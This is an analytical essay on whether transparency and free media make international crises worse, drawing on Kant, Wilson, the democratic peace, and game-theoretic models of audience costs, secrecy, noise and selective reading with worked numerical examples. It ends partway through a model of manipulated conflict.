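# Whether public transparency and free media make international crises worse

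## Openness and crises: the two opposing claims

Governments differ greatly in how much a foreign rival can learn about them by reading. In the 1980s, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington might spend the morning reading defence coverage in the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, then the aviation magazines and the trade press. Andrew (1987), in *Molehunt*, estimated that by lunchtime the officer would have enough information to provoke an espionage trial in the Soviet Union, where the state classified even telephone directories. American officials trying to count Soviet missiles had nothing comparable to read. While domestic critics complained of a "missile gap", the United States secretly photographed Soviet territory from U-2 reconnaissance planes. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960, and the incident wrecked a disarmament summit in Paris, as the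 Eisenhower Library recounts.

Many people expect a transparent country to be a safer rival because others can see what it intends. Some scholars counter that once a confrontation has begun, a free press and open debate spread hostile statements abroad, put leaders under pressure at home, and make the government's real position hard to distinguish from other people's opinions.

### Terms

Public transparency means that anyone, at home or abroad, can learn what a government, company or society is doing and debating. Much of it comes from free media, which are news organisations that can report and criticise without censorship or punishment by the state. An international crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders believe war has become more likely and they have little time to decide. In a crisis, each side most wants to know the other's resolve, meaning how willing it is to fight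 rather than concede.

A signal is a statement or act by which one side conveys its intentions or resolve to another, such as an ultimatum or a call-up of reserves. Noise consists of statements and reports that a foreign reader may mistake for government policy, such as an opposition member's demand for war. Closed states produce noise too. Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, uses the word for messages a state's bureaucracy sends abroad that differ from what the leader meant, which can happen in a country with no free press. The sceptics' point is therefore that openness produces more noise, because it adds many more voices for a foreign reader to sort.

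Public transparency also differs from information that governments give each other, but much of the literature does not distinguish between them. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, two political scientists prominent among the sceptics, speak of transparency whenever "the public or other outsiders" can get information about a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities (quoted by Comor (2002) in *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*). This definition covers both newspapers and arms inspectors. Under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, only governments see what the inspectors find, whereas anyone can read the United Nations register of arms imports and exports, as Foreign Policy's *End of Secrecy* (1998) points out. About 90 countries a year were reporting to the register in the late 1990s, and it revealed a Russian shipment of missile equipment to Iran.

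McCarthy and Fluck (2016), in *The Concept of Transparency in International Relations*, similarly distinguish disclosure to the public from the signals states send one another. The distinction matters because most of the harms sceptics describe require a public audience. A confidential inspection report or a private message between leaders has no such audience unless it leaks, so someone can doubt the value of publicity in a crisis and still want more inspections.

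### The case for openness

The optimistic claim goes back at least to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* of 1795. Kant thought that an inclination to make war seemed inborn in rulers, and he looked for institutions that would check it. Kleingeld's *Kant's theory of peace* sets out the three he settled on: "republican" government within states, a voluntary league among them, and respect for the rights of foreigners as well as citizens. He argued for republican government on the grounds that rulers who don't personally suffer from war find it "the easiest thing in the world to do" (quoted in Schultz 1999, *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*), while the people who do suffer will be more careful if they have a say. Kant also gave publicity a role. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being public. The English philosopher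 Jeremy Bentham made a more practical argument, and McCarthy and Fluck credit him with the view that public scrutiny could overcome the belligerence of Europe's foreign ministries.

Woodrow Wilson, the American president, turned this into a programme near the end of the First World War. The first point in *Wilson's Fourteen Points* (Wilson, 1918) calls for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", with no private understandings afterwards. In the preamble, Wilson described secret covenants as deals made for particular governments and liable to upset the peace without warning. He was asking governments both to publish their treaties and to negotiate them in public. The second demand is much more contentious, and its critics can readily accept the first.

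*The Perils of Global Transparency* (Lindley, 2007) summarises the modern form of the conventional view, which is that transparency usually reduces unwarranted fears and worst-case assumptions, and can thereby calm arms races and prevent wars. On this view, unwarranted fears arise because no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state arms for its own safety, and its neighbours cannot be sure that the arms are for defence. They must decide what the build-up means and then how to respond. If they arm too, they confirm the first state's fears, and governments that want only security can end up in a war none of them wanted. Scholars call this the security dilemma, and their standard example is the crisis of July 1914.

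If misjudged intentions drive the spiral, letting each side look inside the other should slow it. But Foreign Policy states that transparency reveals behaviour, not intent. Americans worried about the prospect of Iranian nuclear weapons but not about British ones, and counting warheads does not explain the difference. Newspapers and parliamentary debates interest the optimists because they seem to show what a country wants and how badly, which a warhead count does not.

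The dispute grew out of attempts to explain the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never go to war with each other. *Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel 2026) reviews some thirty years of research and still reports that democracies are significantly less likely to fight one another. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which exists to promote democracy, commissioned the review, but the finding is old and widely accepted. It applies only to pairs of democracies. When Schultz surveyed the field in 1999, most researchers held that democracies were no less prone to war overall. Openness is only one possible explanation for the democratic peace.

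Schultz sorts the institutional explanations into two groups. In the first, democracy constrains leaders, who are slower to start a war when they can lose office over a damaging or failed one. In the second, democracy reveals information about a government's resolve. Because war harms both sides, there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, but each has a reason to exaggerate its resolve to get better terms, so they may fail to reach one. Opposition parties make exaggeration harder. A government with little support for war cannot easily hide this when its competitors are eager to announce it, and an opposition that backs the government confirms that its threats are real. Schultz credits Eric Siegel with extending the argument to the press, which can tell outsiders about a state's military strength, its policy preferences and the extent of dissent at home.

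People who favour openness tend to argue both that it lets voters restrain leaders and that it exposes bluffs. But these two explanations predict opposite reactions from a state that a democracy has threatened. If openness mainly restrains leaders, the target should doubt the threat and resist more often. If it mainly exposes bluffs, democratic leaders will bluff less, so most of their threats will be genuine and the target should resist less often. Schultz proposed to distinguish between the explanations by counting how often targets resist, but he acknowledged that targets might give way because democracies choose to threaten states that are unlikely to fight back.

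The remaining part of the optimistic claim, that openness reveals peaceful intentions, needs a different kind of evidence. The best support would be a rival's internal papers showing that officials lowered their estimate of the danger after reading the other country's press or debates. Papers showing that they dismissed the same material as propaganda would count against the claim.

### The case against

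Lindley called Lord's 2006 book the most pointed attack on the conventional view. In *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, Lord judged openness good for international politics on balance, but she disputes the expectation that it will bring peace. She and Finel had earlier compared seven historical crises and concluded, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, that openness often made them worse.

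Part of her argument only limits the optimistic claim. Wars also arise from goals that really do conflict, where there is no misunderstanding for better information to clear up. Better information may instead remove useful ambiguity. Foreign Policy gives the example of Israel's undeclared nuclear capability, which other governments know about and are arguably better off politely ignoring than forcing into the open. The stronger part of the sceptical case is that openness itself does harm, through three separate mechanisms.

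The first mechanism is amplification, in which free media and parliaments carry hostile statements across the border and provoke hostile replies. Lord cites the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France came close to war over territory on the upper Nile and each could read the belligerent rhetoric in the other's parliament and newspapers. In her book, she describes "vicious cycles of belligerent words and deeds" (quoted in Aftergood 2006, *The Limits of Transparency*). Evidence for amplification would be a dated article or speech that the government did not inspire, a later hardening of the other side's position, and documents connecting the two. The mechanism did not operate if ministers read the insults and carried on as before, or if the press turned angry only after the governments had hardened their positions, since the coverage was then a result of the hardening.

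The second mechanism is that domestic audiences punish compromise. Lord observes that publicity lets interest groups pressure negotiators and narrows the concessions they can make, which is why Israeli and Palestinian negotiators often worked under a news blackout. Similarly, leaders suffer politically at home if they make a public threat and then back down, a penalty known as an audience cost. Optimists also rely on audience costs, because a threat is easier to believe when abandoning it would hurt the leader who made it.

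Kant expected the public to restrain rulers, whereas the sceptics expect it to stop them from backing down. Which of them is right in a given crisis depends on what the public wants at the time, so a general claim about the effect of public pressure is unlikely to be true. Evidence for the sceptics would include a leader who privately favoured certain terms but refused them for fear of the reaction at home, or a deal that came quickly once the talks became private. Leaders who made concessions publicly and stayed popular would count against them, as would newspapers that pressed for restraint.

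The third mechanism is misreading. A rival that hears many voices may heed the wrong ones, or the ones that suit it. According to Lord, Saddam Hussein saw before the 1991 Gulf War that Congress and the American public were lukewarm about driving his troops out of Kuwait, and concluded that the United States was unwilling to fight a costly war. It is not clear that openness caused this mistake. Saddam correctly saw that Americans were divided but misjudged what their president would do anyway, and he might have misjudged it just as badly if the American government had debated in secret.

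Better evidence would be a rival government's own records citing particular speeches or articles as grounds for a mistaken estimate, when the other government's official signals contradicted that estimate. Even then, some misreading is acceptable if governments judge open rivals more accurately than secretive ones.

Finel and Lord measure openness by things an observer can count, such as the number of political parties or the frequency of data releases, and deliberately leave aside whether anyone understood the information. McCarthy and Fluck object that this measures flows of information and should not be called transparency. The objection seems fair, though it partly supports the sceptics' point that people can receive a lot of information and understand it poorly. The flow of information has also changed since most of these theories were developed. In UC Santa Barbara's *How information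 disorder shapes global politics*, a 2026 account of new research, the scholar Morse says that many theories of international relations assume information is available in a consistent way, and that this is no longer so.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Openness could make crises rarer but more dangerous once they begin, or the reverse. Schultz complained that researchers had tested theories of democracy and war on the frequency of crises, escalation and war itself, with too little recognition that these are different things.

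A hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose two closed states have 20 crises in a century, 4 of which end in war. Now suppose that openness exposes most bluffs early, so that only 8 crises occur, 3 of which end in war. The chance that a crisis ends in war has risen from 20 to 37.5 per cent, but the number of wars has fallen from 4 to 3. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that openness does harm. This can happen without any of the three mechanisms, because openness prevented the crises that were least likely to end in war.

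The third question concerns long rivalries, the years of arming and suspicion between crises, where the case against secrecy is strongest. Defending the U-2 flights ten days after the Soviet Union shot one down, President Eisenhower (1960) called Soviet concealment a major cause of international tension and open societies "the only answer". He promised to revive his 1955 Open Skies proposal for aerial observation of both countries. Moscow had rejected the proposal at once, and Dulles explained in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that Washington had then pushed the U-2 forward. Soviet secrecy thus led to spy flights that ended in a diplomatic rupture.

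The Soviets had some reason to refuse, however. They feared that the Americans would use the pictures to choose targets, and Lord argues more generally that knowing a rival is weak can encourage a strong state to attack. Open Skies was also a plan for two governments to observe each other, so it provides little evidence about what a free Soviet press would have done.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all three questions. Lord suggests that peace, or at least the wish for it, may produce openness. If so, governments will become less open again when the world becomes more dangerous, and a correlation between open societies and peaceful borders would be little evidence of what openness does in a crisis.

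Companies and governments are competing to develop AI, and each may cut back on safety for fear of losing to a rival. Making their progress public could correct exaggerated fears of this kind, or it could worsen them through boasts, public pressure and contradictory reports.

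## Models of public threats

Optimists and sceptics about openness both base their arguments on the audience cost, which is the penalty a leader faces for abandoning a public threat. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, shows how the same penalty can prevent some wars and cause others. The models differ mainly in who hears the threat and what those listeners punish.

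### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has a one-half chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of 60 either way. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 60 = −10, while conceding is worth 0. Each government would rather concede than fight, and each knows this about the other, so neither has reason to believe the other's threat of war.

Now suppose one leader threatens war in a televised speech and would incur an audience cost of 15 by backing down. Conceding is now worth −15 to that leader, which is worse than the −10 from fighting, so the threat becomes credible even though war is no more attractive than before. The other government has made no threat, so conceding is still worth 0 to it and fighting −10, and it gives way. The threatening leader gets the territory without a war and without incurring the audience cost.

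An audience cost of 5 would not have made the threat credible, because the leader would still have preferred retreat to war. A threat is credible when the audience cost is greater than c − pV, where c is the cost of war, p is the probability of winning and V is the value of the prize. In this example, c − pV is 10.

If both leaders have made the speech, each must choose between conceding, for −15, and fighting, for −10, so both fight. This is lock-in, in which public commitments make conceding worse than fighting. An even split would have given each leader 50. The table shows every combination, assuming that two governments that make no threats divide the territory evenly.

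| | B threatens publicly | B makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens publicly | War: −10 each | A gets 100, B gets 0 |
| A makes no threat | A gets 0, B gets 100 | Even split: 50 each |

If the leaders speak in turn and believe each other, the danger is small. A government that has heard a credible threat does worse by answering with its own threat, since giving way is worth 0 and war is worth −10. The danger is greater when both leaders speak before hearing each other, or when one doubts that the other's voters would punish a retreat.

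When both leaders speak at once, each wants to be the only one to threaten, but nothing in the game determines which should stay silent. If both use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to threaten with probability 5/6. War then follows with probability 25/36, or about 69 per cent, even though neither leader is mistaken about the other's strength or costs. Each leader's expected payoff is about 8.

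### Crises that build up over time

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) gave the idea of audience costs its standard form. Its model is a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience costs of backing down rise as the public confrontation goes on.

In the example, suppose the penalty for retreating rises by 3 a day. For the first three days, either leader can retreat with a penalty of at most 9. On the fourth day the penalty reaches 12, and from then on war is the better choice. The delay gives each side a chance to learn about the other. A leader who dreads war has reason to retreat early, while the penalty is small, so a rival who is still escalating on the third day is more likely to be willing to fight. Fearon shows that leaders can learn in this way whether an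 adversary really prefers war to the settlement on offer.

Now suppose one leader's audience cost rises by 6 a day and the other's by 3. The first leader reaches lock-in on the second day, with an audience cost of 12. The opponent would lose 6 by retreating that day and 10 by going to war, and so backs down. Fearon's general result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

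He also concluded, more surprisingly, that observable military strength and observable interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. Both governments could see these things beforehand and took them into account when deciding whether to start a confrontation, so a visibly weak state that enters one anyway is probably unusually determined.

Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences than autocracies, because elections give citizens an easy way to express disapproval. Democracies should then be able to signal their intentions more clearly, which might ease the security dilemma between them. But strong audiences on both sides also leave less time to settle a crisis. If both leaders' audience costs rise by 6 a day, both reach lock-in on the second day, whereas two leaders whose costs rise by 3 a day have until the fourth to find a way out.

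### Why voters would punish a bluff

Fearon assumes in his model that voters punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, and he justifies this by appealing to national honour. Schultz objects that bluffing can be a good strategy, as it is in poker, so it is unclear why a sensible voter would mind. Voters might even be relieved that by backing down from an empty threat, the leader kept the country out of a war it did not want.

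A country gains if foreign governments expect its voters to punish a retreat, because its threats then succeed more often. But once a threat has failed, that advantage is gone, and voters need another reason to punish the leader. The political scientist Alastair Smith proposed that they treat the retreat as evidence of incompetence, since a competent leader would have done well enough in a fight to carry out the threat. Schultz thinks this is incomplete because it does not explain why voters would think less of a leader who threatened and retreated than of one who never made the threat.

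*Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* starts from the strategies voters might use to reward and punish their leaders. These strategies need not be directly connected to what voters think about war and peace, so a public that dislikes war could have good reason to punish a leader who avoided one. If so, surveys asking whether people favour war reveal little about the audience costs their leader faces.

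In *The Watchful Eye*, a draft of an article he published in 2006, Slantchev (2004) explains audience costs by what citizens know. He assumes that citizens want to punish a leader for doing something they would have rejected had they known what the leader knew, but not for honest mistakes. In his model, an audience cost is the fall in a leader's chance of staying in office when citizens learn something unfavourable, so a leader can face one only if citizens have a way to learn it.

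### Opposition parties and independent media

Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) treats the opposition party as the source of people's information. His 1999 article presents a simple crisis game that helps show how this works. A challenger demands something the target holds, and the target concedes or resists. If it resists, the challenger either backs down or fights.

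In the earlier example, a target that resists keeps 100 if the threat is a bluff and gets −10 if it is genuine. Conceding is worth 0. The target should therefore resist unless it thinks the probability that the threat is genuine is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If only half of all threats are genuine and the target cannot tell which, it resists all of them, and half of these crises end in war.

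The model can also include an opposition party that knows whether the government would fight. If the party supports 95 per cent of genuine threats and 5 per cent of bluffs, a threat it supports is genuine with probability 95 per cent, so the target concedes. A threat it condemns is probably a bluff, so the target resists. War breaks out only when the opposition wrongly condemns a genuine threat, which happens in 2.5 per cent of crises. Governments also have less reason to bluff, because only one bluff in twenty succeeds.

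The benefit disappears if the opposition is less reliable. If it were right 85 per cent of the time, its support would raise the target's estimate only to 85 per cent, below the 91 per cent needed, and the target would again resist every threat.

Slantchev notes that the opposition's honesty in Schultz's model depends on the assumption that voters give both the government and the opposition credit or blame for how the policy turns out. An opposition that supports a disastrous threat shares the blame, so it has a reason to support only threats it expects to succeed. Slantchev doubts that voters would behave this way, because the opposition had no part in carrying out the policy.

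When he drops the assumption, the opposition's statements lose most of their value. In his model, the leader and the opposition both want office more than they want good policy. Where a leader can easily repress critics, the opposition supports whatever the government does. Where criticism carries no risk, an ambitious opposition has reason to attack good policies as well as bad ones, so citizens learn little from its attacks. Politicians' statements produce audience costs on their own only in regimes where dissent is risky but possible, and even there only under fairly restrictive conditions.

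Slantchev mentions another possible remedy from the political scientist Kristopher Ramsay, who showed that a foreign rival's presence can give the opposition some reason to be truthful, though only in limited ways. Schultz's result thus seems to depend on how voters treat the opposition, and the freedom to criticise is not enough to produce it.

Independent media can make up for some of what politicians fail to reveal. In Slantchev's model, a competent leader chooses a good policy with probability p, and an incompetent one with a lower probability q. If citizens think their leader is competent with probability μ, the chance of a good policy is g = μp + (1 − μ)q. The media then report whether the policy is good, with some chance of error. Citizens revise their opinion of the leader and compare it with what they expect of the opposition candidate.

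The quality of the press affects how much a leader loses by choosing a bad policy, as an example with p = 0.8, q = 0.4 and μ = 0.5 shows. Leaving aside what the politicians say, suppose the leader has chosen a bad policy and starts with a 50 per cent chance of keeping office. If the press never makes mistakes, its report cuts that chance to 25 per cent. If the press is right three times in four, a bad report cuts the chance to 39 per cent. If the state makes the press call every policy a success, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the leader faces no audience cost.

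Even a fairly unreliable press can therefore make a leader's threats more believable, provided the government does not control it. Slantchev concludes that democracies differ in their capacity for audience costs, depending on how well they protect their media. This is a problem for much of the statistical work. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* that researchers have traditionally used a country's democracy score as a stand-in for its audience costs.

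However, Slantchev's model contains no foreign government. It shows when voters can punish a leader, but in a crisis the rival must also know that voters can do so. He credits Schultz with the view that making the punishment visible to a rival matters more than its severity.

In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) draw a similar conclusion from research on journalism. They argue that to make a threat credible, leaders must constrain themselves twice, first by letting an independent press develop and then by making the threat. A leader who controls the press can retreat quietly, but foreign governments know this and have less reason to believe the threat.

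Potter and Baum also gave reasons to expect a limited effect even where the press is free. Reporters depend on officials for much of their foreign news and often repeat the government's account of events. They are least likely to challenge that account early in a conflict, when the public knows least and is most inclined to support its leaders. Most voters also do not follow foreign policy closely. If the press does not report a failed bluff, or voters do not notice it, they cannot punish the leader for it. But audience costs require only that voters eventually learn the truth, so a press that defers to the government in the first week of a crisis may still make these costs possible if it investigates the retreat afterwards.

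### When closed doors do better

In the models so far, the target suffers no extra loss by giving way in public. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) drops that assumption and gives both governments a domestic audience. If giving way to the public threat in the first example would humiliate the target's leader and cause a political loss of 20, then conceding is worth −20 to the target. War is worth −10, so the target fights. Publicity made the threat credible, but it also made war certain because it made conceding worse for the target than fighting.

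A private threat lets the target concede without its public knowing why, so conceding is again worth 0. But the threatening leader can also retreat unseen, and the threat may be a bluff. The target therefore concedes only if it thinks the threat is likely enough to be real. Kurizaki finds that a private threat with limited credibility can be just as effective as a fully credible public one.

How credible a private threat must be depends on the stakes. With the payoffs used here, the target concedes only if it thinks the probability that the threat is genuine is above 91 per cent. If its losses from war were 160 instead of 60, its payoff from war would be −110, and it would concede at a probability slightly below 50 per cent. But a target that feared war that much would also yield in public rather than fight, even if the humiliation reduced its payoff by 20. Secrecy prevents a war only where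 yielding in public would be worse for the leader than fighting.

Private threats can also gain credibility without involving voters. Anne Sartori's work on diplomacy emphasises reputation, because a government that a rival catches bluffing will find it harder to persuade that rival in later disputes. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that the size of a demand conveys some information. A government that demands a great deal may win a larger concession, but it is less likely to get a smaller one without a fight. Less resolved governments have to weigh that risk, so a large demand can reveal something about resolve even in private. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats (2023)*, an experiment with American respondents, found that both public and private threats conveyed resolve, public ones slightly more so.

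Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada, which Britain and the United States settled in 1903. While a joint tribunal considered the boundary, President Theodore Roosevelt privately let the British know that he was prepared to use force. The British government could accept a tribunal's decision more easily than an open ultimatum. Canadians were furious at the result, but London did not have to explain to them why it had backed down, as it would have after a public threat. The case shows how a private threat could work, but a single illustration cannot show how often such threats succeed.

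Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar examined a different use of publicity in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). Their negotiators try to get better terms by making public promises before talks begin. The idea that domestic constraints can strengthen a negotiator abroad is older. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) calls it the "Schelling conjecture", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A negotiator who can say that voters will not accept less than a certain amount has a reason to hold out for it.

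Suppose two negotiators who have promised nothing would split a prize worth 100 evenly. If only one has promised voters 70, that negotiator gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both have promised 70, they settle for 50 each, and each loses 15 at home for falling short, which leaves 35. Each negotiator does better by making the promise whatever the other does, since 70 is more than 50 and 35 is more than 30. So both promise, and each ends up with 35 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

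A negotiator who hears the other side's promise does best to answer with another, whereas the leader in the earlier example who heard the other's threat first did best to stay silent. This difference matters for policy because it means that speaking in turn offers no protection here. Leventoǧlu and Tarar see secret talks as a solution, because negotiators cannot make public promises when nobody is watching. Their result assumes that the two sides would be punished about equally for breaking their word. If one side's voters were much less forgiving, that side could use its promise to get better terms and would have little reason to want secrecy.

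In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009) applied the argument to crises that can end in war. They showed that public commitments can help one side coerce the other even when each already knows everything relevant about its opponent. When both sides use commitments this way, war can occur without any misunderstanding. This is a problem for the optimistic case, which values publicity mainly because it corrects misunderstandings.

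Leaders may also take a hard line just to impress their own side. David Stasavage's *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) models negotiators whose constituents are unsure whether the negotiators share their interests. When the public can watch the talks, a negotiator can show loyalty by refusing to compromise, even when compromise would serve the public better.

Suppose a deal is worth 50, a breakdown is worth −10, and a tough public stance reduces the chance of a deal from 90 to 60 per cent. The stance lowers the country's expected payoff by 18. A negotiator will still adopt it if a reputation for loyalty is worth more than 18 to his or her career. Negotiating in private removes this incentive, because constituents then see the agreement but not the positions that led to it. It also makes it easier for a negotiator who favours the other side to concede too much.

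Stasavage's model gives a reason to reject Woodrow Wilson's demand for public negotiations, but not his demand for published treaties. Some difficulties remain even when the treaty is published. *In the Shadow of Elections* models leaders whose voters are deciding whom to trust with future negotiations. In the model, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases they accept worse deals than doves would.

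Secret talks have practical drawbacks that these models mostly leave out. According to an event report from Tufts University, early private discussions can build trust and widen the range of possible agreements, but if the secrecy lasts too long, domestic groups can feel blindsided and may refuse to ratify the deal. Participants can also leak true or false accounts to gain an advantage. The scholar Troitskiy applied these points to American efforts since late 2024 to bring Russia and Ukraine to a settlement. Those efforts had alternated between private channels and bursts of public optimism, which may raise public expectations without giving negotiators the full protection of privacy.

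### When publicity helps

A public threat is most likely to keep the peace when only one side has committed itself and the other can yield without humiliation. In the worked example, the threatening leader must face an audience cost above 10 for backing down, and the target's leader a cost below 10 for giving way. An open state threatening a closed one comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the open state's press would report a retreat, while the closed state's censors could hide or excuse one.

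Two open societies are in a harder position because both leaders can commit themselves quickly, and either would have to back down in front of a free press. If these dangers were decisive, crises between democracies should be unusually violent, but the democratic peace suggests that they are not. Democracies may avoid making public threats against each other, or the benefit of clearer information may outweigh the risk that leaders lock themselves in. Some other feature of democracy may also keep the peace. The models alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

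Governments have some control over how hard it is for the other side to yield. They can make a threat public and still agree to a tribunal or some other arrangement that lets the target describe its concession as something else. They can also wait before answering a threat with one of their own, although the prisoner's dilemma gives them a reason not to.

The outcome also depends on what voters punish. In the worked example, once both leaders had made threats, each could only fight or give up the whole territory. If they could still divide it equally, each would get 50 and would prefer this to war unless accepting half carried a political penalty above 60. Voters who punish only empty threats would let both leaders take the deal. Voters who see any compromise as betrayal could push the penalty above 60, and the leaders would then fight.

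## Models of noise and provocation

In audience-cost models, both governments hear the same threat and know who made it. A free press also reports statements by people who make no decisions, and sceptics think hearing them often leaves a rival worse off. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s makes this harder to show than it may seem.

In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) restate Blackwell's theorem that extra information can never harm a single decision-maker who maximises expected utility, because that person can ignore whatever does not help. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows precisely how the information relates to the truth, for example how often newspapers in a peaceful country print calls for war. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko show that information can have negative value for people who know this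 only roughly, depending on their attitude to ambiguity.

The theorem also covers only one decision-maker. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) explains that more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but can hurt some or all of the players in other games. A crisis is not zero-sum, since both sides lose from a war. A sceptic of openness must therefore show either that a rival misreads what it sees or that the two sides' reactions to each other leave them worse off.

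### Mistaking noise for a signal

Suppose a government thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. The rival's foreign ministry then issues a conciliatory statement that 80 per cent of peaceful governments and 20 per cent of hostile ones would issue. A peaceful rival is four times as likely as a hostile one to issue the statement, so the probability that the rival is peaceful rises to 80 per cent.

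The embassy now sends home two newspaper quotations demanding war, one from a retired general and one from an opposition politician. An embassy could find each kind of quotation in 90 per cent of peaceful countries and 95 per cent of hostile ones. Each therefore multiplies the odds of peace by 90/95. Together they reduce the odds from 4:1 to about 3.6:1, so the probability that the rival is peaceful falls only from 80 to 78 per cent. It would take about fifty independent quotations like these to lower it to 20 per cent.

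A reader who mistakes the quotations for official statements needs only two to conclude that the rival is probably hostile. If a hostile rival is four times as likely as a peaceful one to issue an official demand for war, each quotation divides the odds that the rival is peaceful by four. After two quotations, the odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, and the probability that the rival is peaceful falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

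This reader would have done better without newspapers. If the two quotations occur independently, both would appear in 81 per cent of peaceful countries, and the reader would judge all of these countries hostile whatever their governments announced. A reader who saw only official statements would misjudge 20 per cent of peaceful countries. The newspaper reader would recognise more of the hostile countries, at least 90 per cent instead of 80, but mostly because they would judge nearly every country hostile.

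In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave a reason to expect this mistake. He proposed that governments see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are, because they know how much bargaining and confusion lie behind their own policies but see only the results of other states' policies. In the late 1880s, when Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, both countries' agents there behaved provocatively. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy.

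That error did not require a newspaper. Casler and Jost show in their work on bureaucratic noise that a closed state can also mislead a rival through its own officials. Relying only on official sources is risky too. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent. Jervis attributes this partly to their ambassadors, who had talked mostly with the foreign minister, one of a minority of Japanese who favoured the policy. Hearing from a wider range of Japanese people might have corrected the Allies' view.

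Jervis also suggested that leaders tend to overestimate hostility, but he did not conclude that they should always correct for this. A leader may prefer the risk of an unnecessary arms race to the risk of trusting an enemy. To show that noise caused a misjudgement, a historian would therefore need evidence that officials attributed a private person's words to the government. If they did, a clear official denial that they trusted should also have changed their estimate.

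### Selective reading

Unlike the reader in the example above, leaders usually have an opinion to defend, and Jervis's first hypothesis was that they fit new information into their existing beliefs. A free press gives them many reports to choose from. Sceptics cite Nasser's reading of Israel in 1967 as an example.

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag 1999) models this tendency. A person starts with two equally likely hypotheses and receives a series of independent reports, each more likely to be right than wrong. When a report contradicts the hypothesis the person currently favours, there is some chance they misread it as support. They don't notice the mistake and otherwise reason correctly.

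Suppose a leader wrongly believes that a peaceful rival is hostile, and 60 per cent of reports suggest peace while 40 per cent suggest hostility. If the leader misreads a quarter of the reports that suggest peace, which is 15 per cent of the total, the leader sees hostility in 55 per cent of all reports, so on average each new report strengthens the mistake. A leader who misreads only a tenth of the reports that suggest peace sees hostility in 46 per cent of all reports and will eventually learn the truth.

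The same leader is less likely to stay mistaken if the reports are more accurate. If 80 per cent of them were right, even a leader who misread a quarter of those that contradicted his belief would see hostility in only 40 per cent of all reports, and would eventually correct the mistake. If only 52 per cent were right, misreading one contradictory report in twenty would be enough to keep the mistake growing. Newspaper quotations that occur almost as often in peaceful countries as in hostile ones are this kind of weak evidence. Rabin and Schrag prove that with a strong enough bias or weak enough reports, a person can become almost certain of a falsehood despite unlimited information.

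Rabin and Schrag also review experiments in which people drew opposite conclusions from the same material. The psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology identical accounts of the Three Mile Island reactor accident and of a false military alert that could have led to a missile launch. Among the supporters, 54 per cent became more favourable and 7 per cent less so. Among the opponents, 45 per cent became more opposed and 7 per cent less so. Rabin and Schrag note that related work has produced more mixed results. The subjects in these experiments also had no staff of analysts and were not trying to avoid a war.

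If officials read selectively in a real crisis, those who start with different views of a rival should disagree more after reading the same press. But being wrong about the rival does not prove that an official read selectively. Jervis observes that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs, much as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill was right. To detect selective reading, a historian has to look at how officials treated evidence against their views, including those who were right.

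### Provocation in public

Information can also hurt someone who reads it correctly. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two competing manufacturers. Suppose the price of their product is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If neither can see the other's plans, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If one moves first and the other can see its output, the first makes 60 units and the second's best response is to make 30. The second firm's profit falls to 900 because it cannot credibly ignore what it has seen. A well-informed government may likewise have to yield to a rival that mobilises first.

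Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, show how a public message can hurt both sides. Two leaders choose at the same time between aggressive and peaceful policies. Each has a private cost of aggression, *c*, which the other does not know. With illustrative numbers, one leader's payoffs are:

| | Other side aggressive | Other side peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −c | 20 − c |
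| Peaceful | −60 | 0 |

A leader who is peaceful towards an aggressive rival loses 60, while one who takes advantage of a peaceful rival gains only 20, so each side's aggression encourages the other's. A leader whose cost of aggression is 40 prefers peace unless the chance of facing aggression is above 50 per cent. If these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, leaders with costs below about 33 choose aggression. Each leader is then aggressive a third of the time, and both are peaceful in 44 per cent of cases.

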